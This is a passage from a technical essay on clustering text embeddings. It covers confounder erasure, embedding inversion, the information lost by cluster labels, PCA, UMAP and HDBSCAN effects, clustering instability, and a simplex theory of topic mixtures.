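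| Encoder | Purity before | Purity after | Adjusted Rand index before | Adjusted Rand index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIST-small | 0.380 | 0.549 | 0.171 | 0.328 |
| MiniLM | 0.346 | 0.507 | 0.148 | 0.268 |
| MXB-large | 0.328 | 0.493 | 0.134 | 0.279 |
| E5-large | 0.224 | 0.373 | 0.066 | 0.170 |

Every encoder improved on every combination of sources, though sometimes only slightly. E5-small's purity on orders and newspapers rose from 0.289 to 0.290. Even in the best result, nearly half the documents were outside their cluster's main category, so source was only one of the obstacles.

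Language had a larger effect. Fan and colleagues took summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian and counted how often a summary's nearest neighbour was the same decision in another language (Recall@1). For German and Italian with E5-large, Recall@1 rose from 0.18 to 0.83 after they erased language from the embeddings. The encoder had already represented the shared content, but language had dominated the distances. With MiniLM, an encoder for English, Recall@1 rose only from 0.003 to 0.023, because erasing language can't make an encoder understand German and Italian.

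The method needs a label for every document when it learns $P$, and it works poorly with many small categories. Erasing the source did not help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, for example. Erasure can also distort the content when content and confounder are correlated. Suppose each text has two coordinates, subject (+1 for tax, −1 for immigration) and source (+1 for a bill, −1 for a tweet). There are as many bills as tweets, and 80% of the bills are about tax while 80% of the tweets are about immigration. LEACE then sets the second coordinate to zero and replaces the first with subject minus 0.6 times source. A tax bill moves to 0.4, a tax tweet to 1.6 and an immigration tweet to −0.4. The tax bill was nearer to the tax tweet before erasure, but is now nearer to the immigration tweet. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that erasure can bias the remaining content in this way,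 but in their tests on unrelated search and similarity tasks, the erased embeddings did no worse than the originals.

### Erasing a confounder without labels

Often nobody recorded where the documents came from, so there are no source labels. In their November 2026 study, Kiepura and colleagues asked how much of the benefit remains without labels. Their simplest method removes the direction of greatest variance. Another runs k-means and gives LEACE the cluster labels in place of the confounder. A third finds candidate directions to remove with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

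On the three-language Swiss summaries with E5-small, a summary's counterpart was among its ten nearest neighbours 49% of the time before any correction. Removing one direction raised this to 90%, and the k-means method raised it to 97%, the same as LEACE with the true language labels. The k-means clusters had recovered the languages. On Supreme Court summaries from three sources, the k-means method raised the figure from 63% to 79% with E5-small, close to the 80% with true labels. With MiniLM, whose clusters hardly matched the sources, the figure rose from 70% to 72%, compared with 75% with true labels. The sparse autoencoder often removed more of the confounder, but it was not consistently better for finding related texts than removing a similar amount with PCA.

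These methods work when the confounder accounts for most of the distance between vectors. If the subject does instead, k-means finds the subject, and LEACE erases the topics the analyst was looking for. The analyst can't tell which case applies from the vectors alone, and has to read a sample from each cluster or find labels for a few documents.

Erasure is also incomplete. Kiepura and colleagues trained new classifiers to recover the language from Swiss summaries that LEACE had processed with the true labels. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a linear classifier scored 0.58, but a small neural network scored 0.92. Most of the language information therefore remained in a form that linear methods miss, and a network that processes such vectors through nonlinear layers could in principle still use it.

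### Erasure and the description of the network

Erasing language or source usually improves a study of court decisions or policy, because the analyst has decided that these differences are not the subject. But a language network may well need them, since it must represent the language somewhere to continue a Portuguese sentence in Portuguese.

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) looked in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B for information about a sentence's language. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, averaged the token vectors of each sentence and computed a centroid for each language. In the first, middle and last layers, about 98% to 99% of sentences lay closest to the centroid of their own language, although every sentence had an exact counterpart in the other two.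 They had standardised the vectors, so a few dimensions with very large values can't explain this. The result shows that the network represents language throughout, whereas earlier work had suggested that the middle layers represent content largely independently of language. It doesn't show which layers use this information.

If an analyst erases language from Llama's vectors and then clusters them, the clusters might group the sentences neatly by subject. Reporting that "Llama organises sentences by subject regardless of language" would then be false, because the analyst, not Llama, removed the language differences. Standardisation is milder because it changes which vectors count as close but can be reversed to recover the original vectors. Erasure permanently discards directions and produces vectors that the network never computed.

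A confounder may not show up in the clusters even if the vectors are left unmodified. In the Swiss summaries, the direction of greatest variance in E5's vectors separates German from French almost perfectly, so the clusters will split by language. In the crowded layers of Qwen3-8B, language lies outside the two directions that dominate the distances, so clusters may mix the languages even though a simple classifier can identify them almost without error.

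## Calculating what is lost when vectors become cluster labels

Clustering replaces a vector of several hundred numbers with a single label. How much information this loses depends on what the vector held, and experiments that reconstruct texts from their embeddings show that a vector can hold nearly the whole text.

### Recovering a text from its embedding

Reconstructing a text from its vector is called embedding inversion. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, a system trained to do this. Vec2Text guesses a text from the vector, encodes the guess with the same encoder, compares the new vector with the target, and rewrites the guess to bring the two vectors closer. In one example, its first guess described Nabo Gass as an artist born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. After three rewrites, it recovered the exact sentence,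 which describes Gass as a painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen.

Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages from their GTR-base embeddings, which contain 768 numbers each. This took 50 rounds of rewriting, with a search over several candidates in each round. Without the search it recovered 41%, and its first guess was never exactly right. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it exactly recovered 61% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8% of texts of about 81 tokens, though it still got most of the words in the longer ones.

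Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main test and got 94%. They also matched the 8% on longer texts. On the shorter ada-002 texts they got 5% instead of 61%, because Morris and colleagues had not released the system trained for that length and they had to use one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. Since they reused the released systems, their study confirms the measurements but doesn't show that training Vec2Text from scratch would work as well.

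Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on two commercial encoders and on GTR-base. These are the shares of texts it recovered exactly, apart from capitals and surrounding spaces:

| Encoder | Instructions about health | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| mistral-embed (Mistral) | 31.6% | 18.5% |
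| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and each encoder had a single training run. Vec2Text was limited to five rounds with no search over candidates, which probably explains much of the gap between GTR-base's figures here and the earlier 92%. The low rates therefore don't show that the vectors lack the information. Many health questions also start with a stock phrase such as "What are the symptoms of", and Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how much Vec2Text could guess without the vector, so the high rates may overstate how much information the vectors contain.

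All these encoders produce one vector per text. For decoder-only language models, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts produce different vectors at the final position, except at parameter values that random initialisation and ordinary training have zero probability of reaching. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no two identical vectors. Given the vectors at every position of one layer, their algorithm recovered all of its 100 test prompts from GPT-2 by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up, also starts from one vector per position. Recovery from the final vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left finding an efficient method to others.

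Different vectors can be very close together. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was only 0.001 apart. The exact wording of a text seems to depend on such small differences, while its subject does not. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to GTR-base vectors, search results got about 2% worse, but the reconstruction score (BLEU, which counts matching word sequences) fell to 13% of its original value. Seputis and Langerak rounded each number in the vectors to 8 bits. On one collection, this left search quality unchanged but cut the reconstruction score from 59 to 19. Clustering changes the vectors far more than the noise or rounding did, because it treats every vector in a cluster as the centroid.

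### How many bits a label can carry

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If a share $p_k$ of the texts falls in cluster $k$, the label $C$ carries

$$H(C) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k \;\le\; \log_2 K$$

bits on average. This quantity is the entropy of the label, and it reaches the maximum only when all clusters are the same size. For 100 clusters the maximum is 6.64 bits. If half the texts share one cluster and the rest are spread evenly over the other 99, the entropy drops to

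$$\tfrac12\log_2 2 + \tfrac12\log_2 198 = 4.31 \text{ bits}.$$

Picking out one text from a million takes $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$ bits. A label from 100 equal clusters narrows the million down to 10,000. If one cluster holds half the texts and the other 99 share the rest equally, the label narrows them to 500,000 half the time and to about 5,050 otherwise. A 768-number vector takes 6,144 bits even after rounding to 8 bits per number.

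The 6.64 bits have to cover everything the label conveys about the text: subject, language, tone, negation and the rest. For a single property $Y$, such as whether a review is positive, the information in the label is

$$I(Y;C) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

the average reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ from learning the label. This is the mutual information of $Y$ and $C$. When the label depends on the text only through the vector $h$, the data-processing inequality holds:

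$$Y \to h \to C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(Y;C) \le I(Y;h).$$

Processing a vector can't add information about the text it came from, so no later step that works from the labels alone can restore what clustering discarded.

A cluster's top words add no information about a particular document beyond its label, because every document in the cluster gets the same list. This is true even though the words come from the texts and not from the labels.

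The two sides of the inequality can be equal. If all positive reviews are in one cluster and all negative ones in another, the label keeps all the information the vector holds about sentiment. Measuring the loss therefore requires, for each property, a sample of texts with known values of $Y$ and a table of those values against the labels. Suppose half of 1,000 reviews are positive, and the reviews fall into two equal clusters, one 90% positive and the other 10% positive. The label then carries 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to determine a review's sentiment. If both clusters are 50% positive, it carries none.

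With many clusters and few texts, chance alone makes the estimate too high. For 100 clusters, 1,000 texts and an unrelated yes-or-no property, the estimate will average about 0.07 bits. Shuffling the values of $Y$ and recalculating gives this baseline. $I(Y;h)$ is hard to measure directly in hundreds of dimensions, so a practical substitute is to train one classifier on the vectors and another on the labels and compare their accuracy on new texts. If the classifier trained on the vectors fails, that is weak evidence that they lack information about $Y$, since a better classifier might succeed.

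### Variance is a poor measure of what survives

A more common summary of a clustering is the share of variance it keeps. Applying the identity behind k-means to each cluster, with the overall average $\mu$ as the other point, and adding up the results gives

$$\underbrace{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \mu\rVert^2}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\sum_k n_k \lVert c_k - \mu\rVert^2}_{\text{between clusters}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert h_i - c_k\rVert^2}_{\text{within clusters}},$$

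where cluster $k$ has $n_k$ vectors and centroid $c_k$. Replacing vectors by their centroids keeps the between-cluster part and discards the within-cluster part. The latter is the sum $\phi$ that k-means minimises, so k-means keeps as much variance as it can for a given $K$.

Yet it can keep almost all the variance and lose a distinction the network needs. Take four equally common sentences, with subject matter in the first coordinate and negation in the second:

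| Sentence | Vector | Centroid with two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| The vaccine is safe. | (10, 1) | (10, 0) |
| The vaccine is not safe. | (10, −1) | (10, 0) |
| The bridge is safe. | (−10, 1) | (−10, 0) |
| The bridge is not safe. | (−10, −1) | (−10, 0) |

The overall average is $(0, 0)$, and each vector's squared distance from it is $10^2 + 1^2 = 101$, for a total of 404. The best two clusters separate vaccines from bridges. Of the total, 400 lies between clusters and 4 within them, so the clustering keeps $100/101$ of the variance, about 99%. The cluster labels preserve one full bit of information about subject matter and none about negation, because each cluster contains one negated and one plain sentence.

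Suppose a later layer reads only the second coordinate, perhaps to select between the continuations "so people can use it" and "so people should avoid it". It is always right with the original vectors, but only half the time with the centroids, because their second coordinate is 0 for all four sentences. Losing the negation coordinate matters even though it is small, because the layer's weights can multiply it by any amount.

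Standardising the coordinates first turns the vectors into $(\pm1, \pm1)$. Grouping by subject then keeps exactly half the variance, and so does grouping by negation. Two clusters can still capture only one of these distinctions, and which one k-means finds depends on its starting centres.

In the example, all the information about negation is in the residual, the vector minus its centroid. *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units* (2024) tested the residuals of a real network, HuBERT, which encodes speech and whose vectors researchers often replace with k-means labels. The residuals contained information about who was speaking. This doesn't prove that the labels had lost it, since both can contain the same information, and the labels did contain speaker information. But pitch was harder to recover from the labels than from the original vectors in one of the layers tested. An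 analyst who can predict a property from the residuals knows at least that the vectors within a cluster differ in that property.

### Independent features need exponentially many clusters

Four clusters would solve the problem in the example, one for each combination of subject and negation. This approach becomes impractical as the number of features grows. If a vector records $m$ independent yes-or-no features, each with equally likely answers, then the features together have an entropy of $m$ bits. A label that determines all of them must carry at least $m$ bits, so

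$$\log_2 K \ge m, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad K \ge 2^m.$$

Giving each combination of ten binary features its own cluster takes 1,024 clusters, and twenty features take 1,048,576. A dataset of a million texts would have fewer texts than clusters. A vector needs only one direction per feature, so twenty numbers are enough, and a later layer can read any of them with a weighted sum. If an analyst uses 100 clusters, the labels lose at least 13.36 of the 20 bits, however good the clustering algorithm is.

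Features of real texts are often correlated or lopsided, which reduces the number of clusters needed. If only 2% of texts are negated, negation has an entropy of 0.14 bits, so a label that ignores it would lose little information on average but would still be wrong about every negated text.

### PCA before clustering

Most pipelines lose information before clustering starts, because they first reduce the number of dimensions. The data-processing inequality applies to this step too, so a better clustering algorithm can't recover information lost in the reduction.

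PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance, so it can reconstruct the original vectors with the smallest total squared error of any linear reduction to the same number of dimensions. Dropping coordinates can bring two points closer together but never move them farther apart, so two texts that are close after PCA may have been far apart before it.

Reducing the four sentence vectors to one dimension with PCA keeps the subject coordinate and 99% of the variance. "The vaccine is safe" and "The vaccine is not safe" then become the same point, so even asking for four clusters can no longer separate them. This can happen in practice. In the crowded layers of Qwen3-8B, the two dominant directions held no usable information about language.

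### What UMAP preserves

UMAP tries to preserve which points are neighbours instead of preserving variance. As Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ibUMAP*, describe it, the algorithm first links each vector to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph, then gives every vector a starting position in the smaller space. After that, it repeatedly pulls linked points together and pushes randomly drawn pairs apart. Two points with squared distance $s$ in the smaller space count as connected to the degree

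$$w = \frac{1}{1 + a\,s^{\,b}},$$

where UMAP derives $a$ and $b$ from the user's settings for how tightly to pack the points. BERTopic's defaults are 15 neighbours and five dimensions.

UMAP can keep a distinction that PCA drops. Suppose a collection contains hundreds of near-copies of each of the four sentences. The 15 nearest neighbours of any copy are then copies of the same sentence, so the neighbour graph has four disconnected parts, which UMAP can place as four separate groups. Plain and negated sentences stay apart, but the distances between groups no longer show that the gap between subjects was ten times the gap between plain and negated sentences.

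Real texts also differ in many other ways, which we can model as 100 further dimensions of random variation, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two texts with the same subject and the same negation then averages 200, with a standard deviation of about 28. A difference in subject adds 400, so neighbours nearly always share a subject. A difference in negation adds only 4, so neighbours share it only a little more often than chance. The graph and the positions that UMAP computes from it therefore contain hardly any information about negation.

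Because UMAP doesn't preserve long distances, two topics that appear side by side on a UMAP plot need not be similar. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly treat closeness between clusters as similarity despite published warnings. It also cites evidence that UMAP and the related method t-SNE are better than PCA for spotting clusters. However, *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) describes theoretical evidence that any method for plotting data in a fixed, small number of dimensions must misrepresent the data points' neighbourhoods for almost all inputs.

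UMAP can also create clusters. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) warns that, when mishandled, it produces false structure and splits data too finely. This may have happened in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025), which studied a network that decodes radio signals. Clustering one layer's vectors after UMAP gave 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Clustering them without UMAP gave 139, some of which corresponded to especially strong or weak signals. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the clusters without UMAP covered fewer samples (19,000 instead of 24,000). UMAP also made the clusters more compact, which an analyst could easily mistake for an improvement.

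*A Manifold-Aware Topic Modeling Approach via Rank-Based Prototypes* (Almeida and Pedronette, 2026) tests a topic model with and without UMAP on three text collections. The model chooses 50 real documents as exemplars and builds topics from their neighbours. One variant compares ranked lists of neighbours, and the other, called diffusion, spreads similarity through the neighbour graph. The table shows how adding UMAP changed purity and coherence. Coherence is $C_v$, a score based on how often a topic's top words appear near each other.

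| Variant | Score | 20 Newsgroups | New York Times | Web of Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked lists | Purity | +0.017 | +0.061 | −0.002 |
| Ranked lists | Coherence | −0.026 | −0.053 | −0.028 |
| Diffusion | Purity | −0.004 | −0.027 | −0.097 |
| Diffusion | Coherence | +0.039 | −0.044 | −0.009 |

UMAP lowered coherence in five of the six cases and purity in four. It did the most harm on Web of Science, a collection of scientific abstracts from seven disciplines. Almeida and Pedronette think the original vectors already separated these disciplines well, so UMAP only added distortion. With three runs per setting, the smallest differences could be chance, and neither variant uses k-means or HDBSCAN, so BERTopic might respond differently. Still, on the New York Times articles, the same reduction of the same embeddings helped one method and hurt another. Whether UMAP preserves the topics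 therefore depends on the pipeline, and an analyst can check a particular one by running it with and without UMAP.

### HDBSCAN and its outliers

To find dense regions, HDBSCAN first gives each point a core distance, the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, which is large in sparse regions. It then measures the distance between points $a$ and $b$ as

$$d_{\text{reach}}(a,b) = \max\{\text{core}(a),\ \text{core}(b),\ d(a,b)\},$$

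which keeps isolated points away from everything else. The algorithm links all points by the shortest possible tree and cuts the links from longest to shortest. As the tree breaks up, pieces below a minimum size don't count as clusters. HDBSCAN selects the pieces that persist over the widest range of cuts, weighted by their number of points, and labels everything outside them −1, for outliers.

For example, suppose points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 11, 20, 21, 22 and 23, with $k = 2$ and a minimum cluster size of 3. The core distance of the point at 11 is 9, so its reach distance to every other point is at least 9. Cutting the links of that length leaves two groups of four and a lone point, which becomes an outlier. But k-means with two clusters must assign every point to a cluster, so the point at 11 joins the left-hand group and moves its centroid from 1.5 to 3.4.

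Leaving out outliers makes topics cleaner, but HDBSCAN can leave out a large part of a collection. In *TriTopic*, Egger (2026) ran BERTopic on samples from four standard collections. An average of 18.8% of documents were outliers, from 8.6% for BBC news to 27.8% for AG News. Egger was promoting a competing tool, and the samples had at most 2,000 documents, so other collections may lose more or less.

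Losing the outliers may be tolerable when summarising an archive, but it is a bigger problem when describing the network, which processes outliers like any other input. The outliers also may not be a random sample. A text that combines two subjects may lie in the sparse region between two dense groups, so dropping outliers can remove the mixed texts that would show whether the network keeps the subjects separate.

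Users can change HDBSCAN's settings to reduce the number of outliers. In *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, Compton (2025) studied 1,140 BERTopic runs with varied settings and concluded that reducing outliers mainly enlarges the biggest topics. The evidence for this is mixed, because the correlation between the number of outliers and Compton's measure of imbalance was −0.55 on the smaller collection and +0.57 on the larger one. Moreover, the formula Compton gives for imbalance, $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, actually rises as the topics become more equal in size.

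HDBSCAN also doesn't let the user set the number of clusters. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of about 271,000 Reddit documents, asked BERTopic for between 10 and 15 topics in six runs. Five of the runs gave the same five topics plus outliers, partly because the minimum cluster size was 541 documents. Those six labels can carry at most 2.58 bits per document, less than the requested number of topics could carry.

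### Different runs give different clusters

Two BERTopic runs on the same texts with the same settings can produce different results. The main source of randomness is UMAP, which draws random pairs of points to push apart. When several processors move points at once, the order of their updates can also change the result. These small changes in position can then change the labels HDBSCAN assigns, because a group near the threshold may split in one run and stay whole in the next.

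Chen and colleagues measured the effect on protein data from 56,962 cells. They ran UMAP five times without fixing the random seed and clustered each result with the same HDBSCAN settings. The layouts were similar, with a typical correlation of 0.94 between their distances. But the number of clusters ranged from 37 to 45, and about 21% of cells typically changed cluster between two runs, even after the clusters were matched as well as possible. The median adjusted Rand index was 0.61. Their own variant of UMAP produced almost identical layouts, with a correlation of 0.999, but 22% of cells still changed cluster, so similar layouts don't guarantee similar clusters.

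These were cells, not texts, so the share for a text collection could be quite different. Egger reports an adjusted Rand index of about 0.72 between runs of standard topic-modelling tools but gives few details of how he measured it. In his benchmark, BERTopic's agreement with the true categories also varied little between seeds (standard deviation 0.026). That is a weaker kind of stability, because two runs can match the categories equally well but group the documents differently.

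Topics from different runs can have similar top words even when the clusters differ. Compton found no relationship between how many sentences a run covered and how closely its topic names matched those of earlier runs. He took this as a sign that the names don't reflect changes in the clusters.

Random variation uses up part of the label's capacity. Suppose that, after matching 100 equal clusters across runs, each text gets its usual label 80% of the time and one of the other 99 at random otherwise. The uncertainty that remains even when the text is known is

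$$H(C \mid \text{text}) = 0.72 + 0.2\log_2 99 = 2.05 \text{ bits},$$

where 0.72 is the entropy of an 80–20 choice. So only 4.59 of the label's 6.64 bits depend on the text, and the rest depend on the run.

Fixing the seed makes the runs agree. In the cell data it gave identical labels every time, though UMAP took three times as long. But this only picks one of the possible results and hides the others. A more informative check is to run the pipeline with, say, ten seeds and record for each pair of documents the share of runs that put them in the same cluster:

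$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}\!\left[C_i^{(r)} = C_j^{(r)}\right].$$

Pairs with values near 1 or 0 are stable, and pairs with values near 0.5 depend on the seed. An analyst can then restrict claims to the groups that stay together across seeds.

Stable clusters can still be wrong. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) generated 50 artificial collections from known topics and fitted LDA to each 50 times. The fits generally agreed with one another more than with the true topics. The two-cluster solution for the four sentences is an extreme case, because k-means can find it in every run even though it contains no information about negation.

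### What soft assignment recovers

Soft assignment gives each vector a share in every cluster instead of one label. A common form is

$$p_k(h) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h - c_k\rVert^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-\lVert h - c_j\rVert^2/\tau)},$$

where the analyst chooses $\tau$, and larger values give more even shares. The limit of $\log_2 K$ bits no longer applies, because the shares can take any value between 0 and 1. Soft assignment also keeps some information about texts between clusters. A vector halfway between the vaccine and bridge centroids gets equal shares, where a hard label would have to pick one.

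It doesn't recover negation in the example. Both $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a squared distance of 1 from one centroid and 401 from the other, so their shares are identical for every $\tau$. The reason is visible in the ratio of two shares:

$$\log\frac{p_j(h)}{p_k(h)} = \frac{2\,h\cdot(c_j - c_k) + \lVert c_k\rVert^2 - \lVert c_j\rVert^2}{\tau}.$$

The shares depend on $h$ only through its components along the differences between centroids. These differences span at most $K - 1$ dimensions, so with 100 clusters and 768-dimensional vectors, at least 669 dimensions have no effect on the shares. A property can affect the shares only if it shifts a vector along the remaining dimensions.

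The shares also depend heavily on $\tau$. For the vector $(2, 1)$, which is somewhat closer to the vaccine centroid, $\tau = 80$ gives a mixture of 73% and 27%, and $\tau = 400$ gives 55% and 45%. With $\tau = 1$, the second share is negligible, so the result is effectively a hard label. A claim such as "this text is 27% about bridges" therefore partly reflects the analyst's choice of $\tau$. Equal shares don't prove that a text is a blend either, since the vector $(0, 500)$ also gets 50% and 50%, although it is far from both centroids.

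BERTopic computes HDBSCAN's membership probabilities after running UMAP. These probabilities can show that a text lies near the edge of a cluster in the reduced space, but they can't restore a distinction that UMAP removed. A description that keeps both negation and subject matter needs a separate entry for each, which is the approach sparse autoencoders take.

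## Judging when topic structure survives clustering

Cluster labels discard negation and tone, but clustering might lose little of importance to someone who only wants to know what a collection is about. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) makes the most precise case for this view by proving what averaged word vectors preserve when documents are mixtures of topics.

### Documents as points in a simplex

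The argument assumes that documents come from the same kind of recipe as in LDA. Topic $k$ gives word $v$ the probability $\beta_{k,v}$, and a document with topic mixture $\theta$ draws each of its words independently. Every word has one fixed vector $h_v$, as in Word2Vec. The document's vector is the average of its words' vectors. In a long document, this average comes close to its expected value,

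$$\mu = \sum_v P(v \mid \theta)\, h_v = \sum_v \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k\, \beta_{k,v}\, h_v = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k\, c_k, \qquad c_k = \sum_v \beta_{k,v}\, h_v.$$

The vector $c_k$ is the average word vector of topic $k$. Since the shares $\theta_k$ are never negative and add up to one, $\mu$ lies in the simplex with corners $c_1, \dots, c_K$, which is a triangle for three topics and a tetrahedron for four. A document about a single topic sits at a corner, and every other document sits at the average of the corners weighted by its topic shares.

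If the topics form a true simplex, averaging can't give a text with two subjects the same vector as a text with one subject in between, the risk raised earlier, because only an equal mixture of topics 1 and 2 lies midway between their corners. $K$ topics form a true simplex only if the vectors have at least $K-1$ dimensions and no corner is a combination of the others with positive or negative weights that sum to 1. Four topics at the corners of a square don't form one, because an equal mixture of either pair of opposite corners lies at the centre. Vectors of 768 numbers allow a simplex of up to 769 topics, though two topics with nearly the same average vector would still be hard to tell apart.

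Freyaldenhoven gives a construction that guarantees a true simplex, provided that no topic's word distribution is a combination of the others and the documents' mixtures vary enough. It chooses the word vectors so that

$$h_v \cdot h_u = \frac{P(v,u)}{P(v)\,P(u)} - 1,$$

where $P(v,u)$ is the probability that two words drawn from the same document are $v$ and $u$. The dot product is positive for words that share documents more often than chance would predict. Word2Vec aims at the logarithm of the same ratio, and Freyaldenhoven proves that vectors which hit that target exactly would preserve the same geometry up to a bounded distortion. Trained Word2Vec vectors only approximate the target.

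If the assumptions hold, averaging keeps the whole topic mixture, apart from sampling error that shrinks as documents get longer. Nearby vectors then belong to documents with similar mixtures, so a cluster groups documents about similar things. Any serious loss happens in the next step, when clustering replaces each document's vector with a cluster label.

### From a mixture to a label

Suppose the cluster centres sit exactly at the corners. Let $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest distances between two corners. Freyaldenhoven proves that a document gets the label of its dominant topic whenever that topic's share is above

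$$1 - \eta, \qquad \eta = \frac{d_{\min}}{2\,d_{\max}}.$$

To see why, let the dominant share be $1-\delta$. The document is then at most $\delta\, d_{\max}$ from its own corner, so it is at least $d_{\min} - \delta\, d_{\max}$ from every other corner. Its own corner is the closest if $\delta < \eta$.

When all topics are equally far apart, $\eta$ is one half, so a topic that makes up more than half of a document always determines the label. The table shows three invented documents in a triangle with sides of length 1.

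| Document | Topic mixture | Distance to corner 1 | Distance to corner 2 | Distance to corner 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.55, 0.45, 0) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 1 |
| B | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| C | (0.45, 0.55, 0) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 2 |

Document A is nearly half about topic 2. It gets the same label as B, which hardly mentions topic 2, and a different label from C, which has almost the same mixture as A. In the simplex, A is 0.10 from C and 0.44 from B. Each label correctly names its document's dominant topic. But if a collection contained only documents like A, topic 2 would be missing from the label counts even though it accounts for 45% of the words.

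Labels can be wrong when the topics are unevenly spaced. With corners at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(10,1)$, topics 1 and 2 are close together and topic 3 is far away, and the guarantee now requires a dominant share of 95%. A document that is 90% topic 1 and 10% topic 3 lies at $(1, 0.1)$, very close to corner 2, so it is labeled topic 2, which it doesn't contain. Real collections often include closely related subjects alongside a very different one, so the "more than half" rule is optimistic.

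### When k-means can find the true groups

k-means places its centres at the averages of groups, which need not be corners. Freyaldenhoven therefore also considers documents that gather around a few typical mixtures, or archetypes, such as "half genetics, half data analysis". Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between two archetypes in the embedding space. If every document lies within $\Delta/4$ of its archetype, the true grouping is a fixed point of k-means: once the algorithm reaches it, nothing changes.

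The average of a group also lies within $\Delta/4$ of the group's archetype, so each document is less than $\Delta/2$ from its own group's average and more than $\Delta - \Delta/4 - \Delta/4 = \Delta/2$ from any other group's average. So no document changes cluster, and the averages stay where they are.

The condition ensures that k-means won't leave the true grouping, but a run may never reach it, because other groupings can be fixed points too. For example, the four corners of a rectangle 10 wide and 1 high, which k-means sometimes split badly, satisfy the condition. With archetypes at the midpoints of the short sides, $\Delta$ is 10 and each point is 0.5 from its archetype, under the limit of 2.5. But the bad clustering, which puts the two top points in one cluster and the two bottom points in the other, is also a fixed point.

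An analyst can check the condition by using the final k-means centres as the archetypes. Freyaldenhoven's application did not meet it. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a 500-word economic description of each of 363 US metropolitan areas, and k-means sorted the descriptions into five clusters. With vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, 90% of the variance remained within the clusters. If five clusters of those sizes met the condition, at most about 14% would remain within them. Freyaldenhoven therefore claims only to have found groups of similar descriptions, not true groups.

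Those groups were still informative. Freyaldenhoven estimated how employment in each area responds to a shock and measured how much of the variation across areas the clusters accounted for. Clusters of the OpenAI vectors accounted for 27.1%, compared with 16.7% for clusters based on industry mix, education and other statistics. This shows that labels can be useful for describing texts, and the things those texts describe, even when the labels discard most of the variance. The comparison used the same data for fitting and evaluation, so it doesn't show that the clusters would improve forecasts.

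The application is much weaker evidence about the transformer that produced the vectors. The word vectors that Freyaldenhoven computed from co-occurrence counts, without any language network, scored 24.3%, and Word2Vec vectors trained on the descriptions scored 28.3%.

### Where the argument stops

The simplex result does not account for word order. "The court overruled the agency" and "The agency overruled the court" contain the same words, so averaging fixed word vectors gives the same result for both. A transformer can give the two sentences different averages. Freyaldenhoven says that contextual transformers fall outside the theory and includes one only as a benchmark.

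Context changes the algebra even if documents follow the topic recipe exactly. The average vector of an ambiguous word such as "metal" now depends on the document's mixture. Writing this average as $h_v(\theta)$, the same derivation gives

$$\mu = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k\, c_k(\theta), \qquad c_k(\theta) = \sum_v \beta_{k,v}\, h_v(\theta).$$

The corners move with the document, so the average need not be a linear function of the mixture. The movement could help clustering by pulling ambiguous words towards the right subject, or it could bend the simplex so that different mixtures overlap. The outcome depends on the network, and the theory for fixed vectors can't predict it.

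Real vectors also vary in ways that no topic mixture captures, such as the language of the Swiss court summaries, and k-means may group the vectors by these differences instead of by subject.

### Random vectors also form topics

The derivation of the simplex uses no property of the word vectors $h_v$, so, as Freyaldenhoven points out, the result holds for any vectors, including random ones. If the lookup table were filled with random numbers and never trained, the average vectors of long documents would still lie in a simplex with the topics at its corners.

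With random vectors, distances between documents simply reflect word counts. If the $d$ numbers in each word's vector are independent, with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, the expected squared distance between two long documents is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mu - \mu' \rVert^2 = \sum_v \bigl(P(v \mid \theta) - P(v \mid \theta')\bigr)^2.$$

Suppose two topics each spread their probability evenly over 100 words of their own. Documents about different topics then have a squared distance of $200 \times 0.01^2 = 0.02$. Chance variation in word choice adds about 0.004 for two documents of 500 words, so the topics stand out clearly. For two documents of 50 words it adds about 0.04, which makes the topics much harder to see. Training can help by giving words of the same topic similar vectors, so which of them a short text contains matters less.

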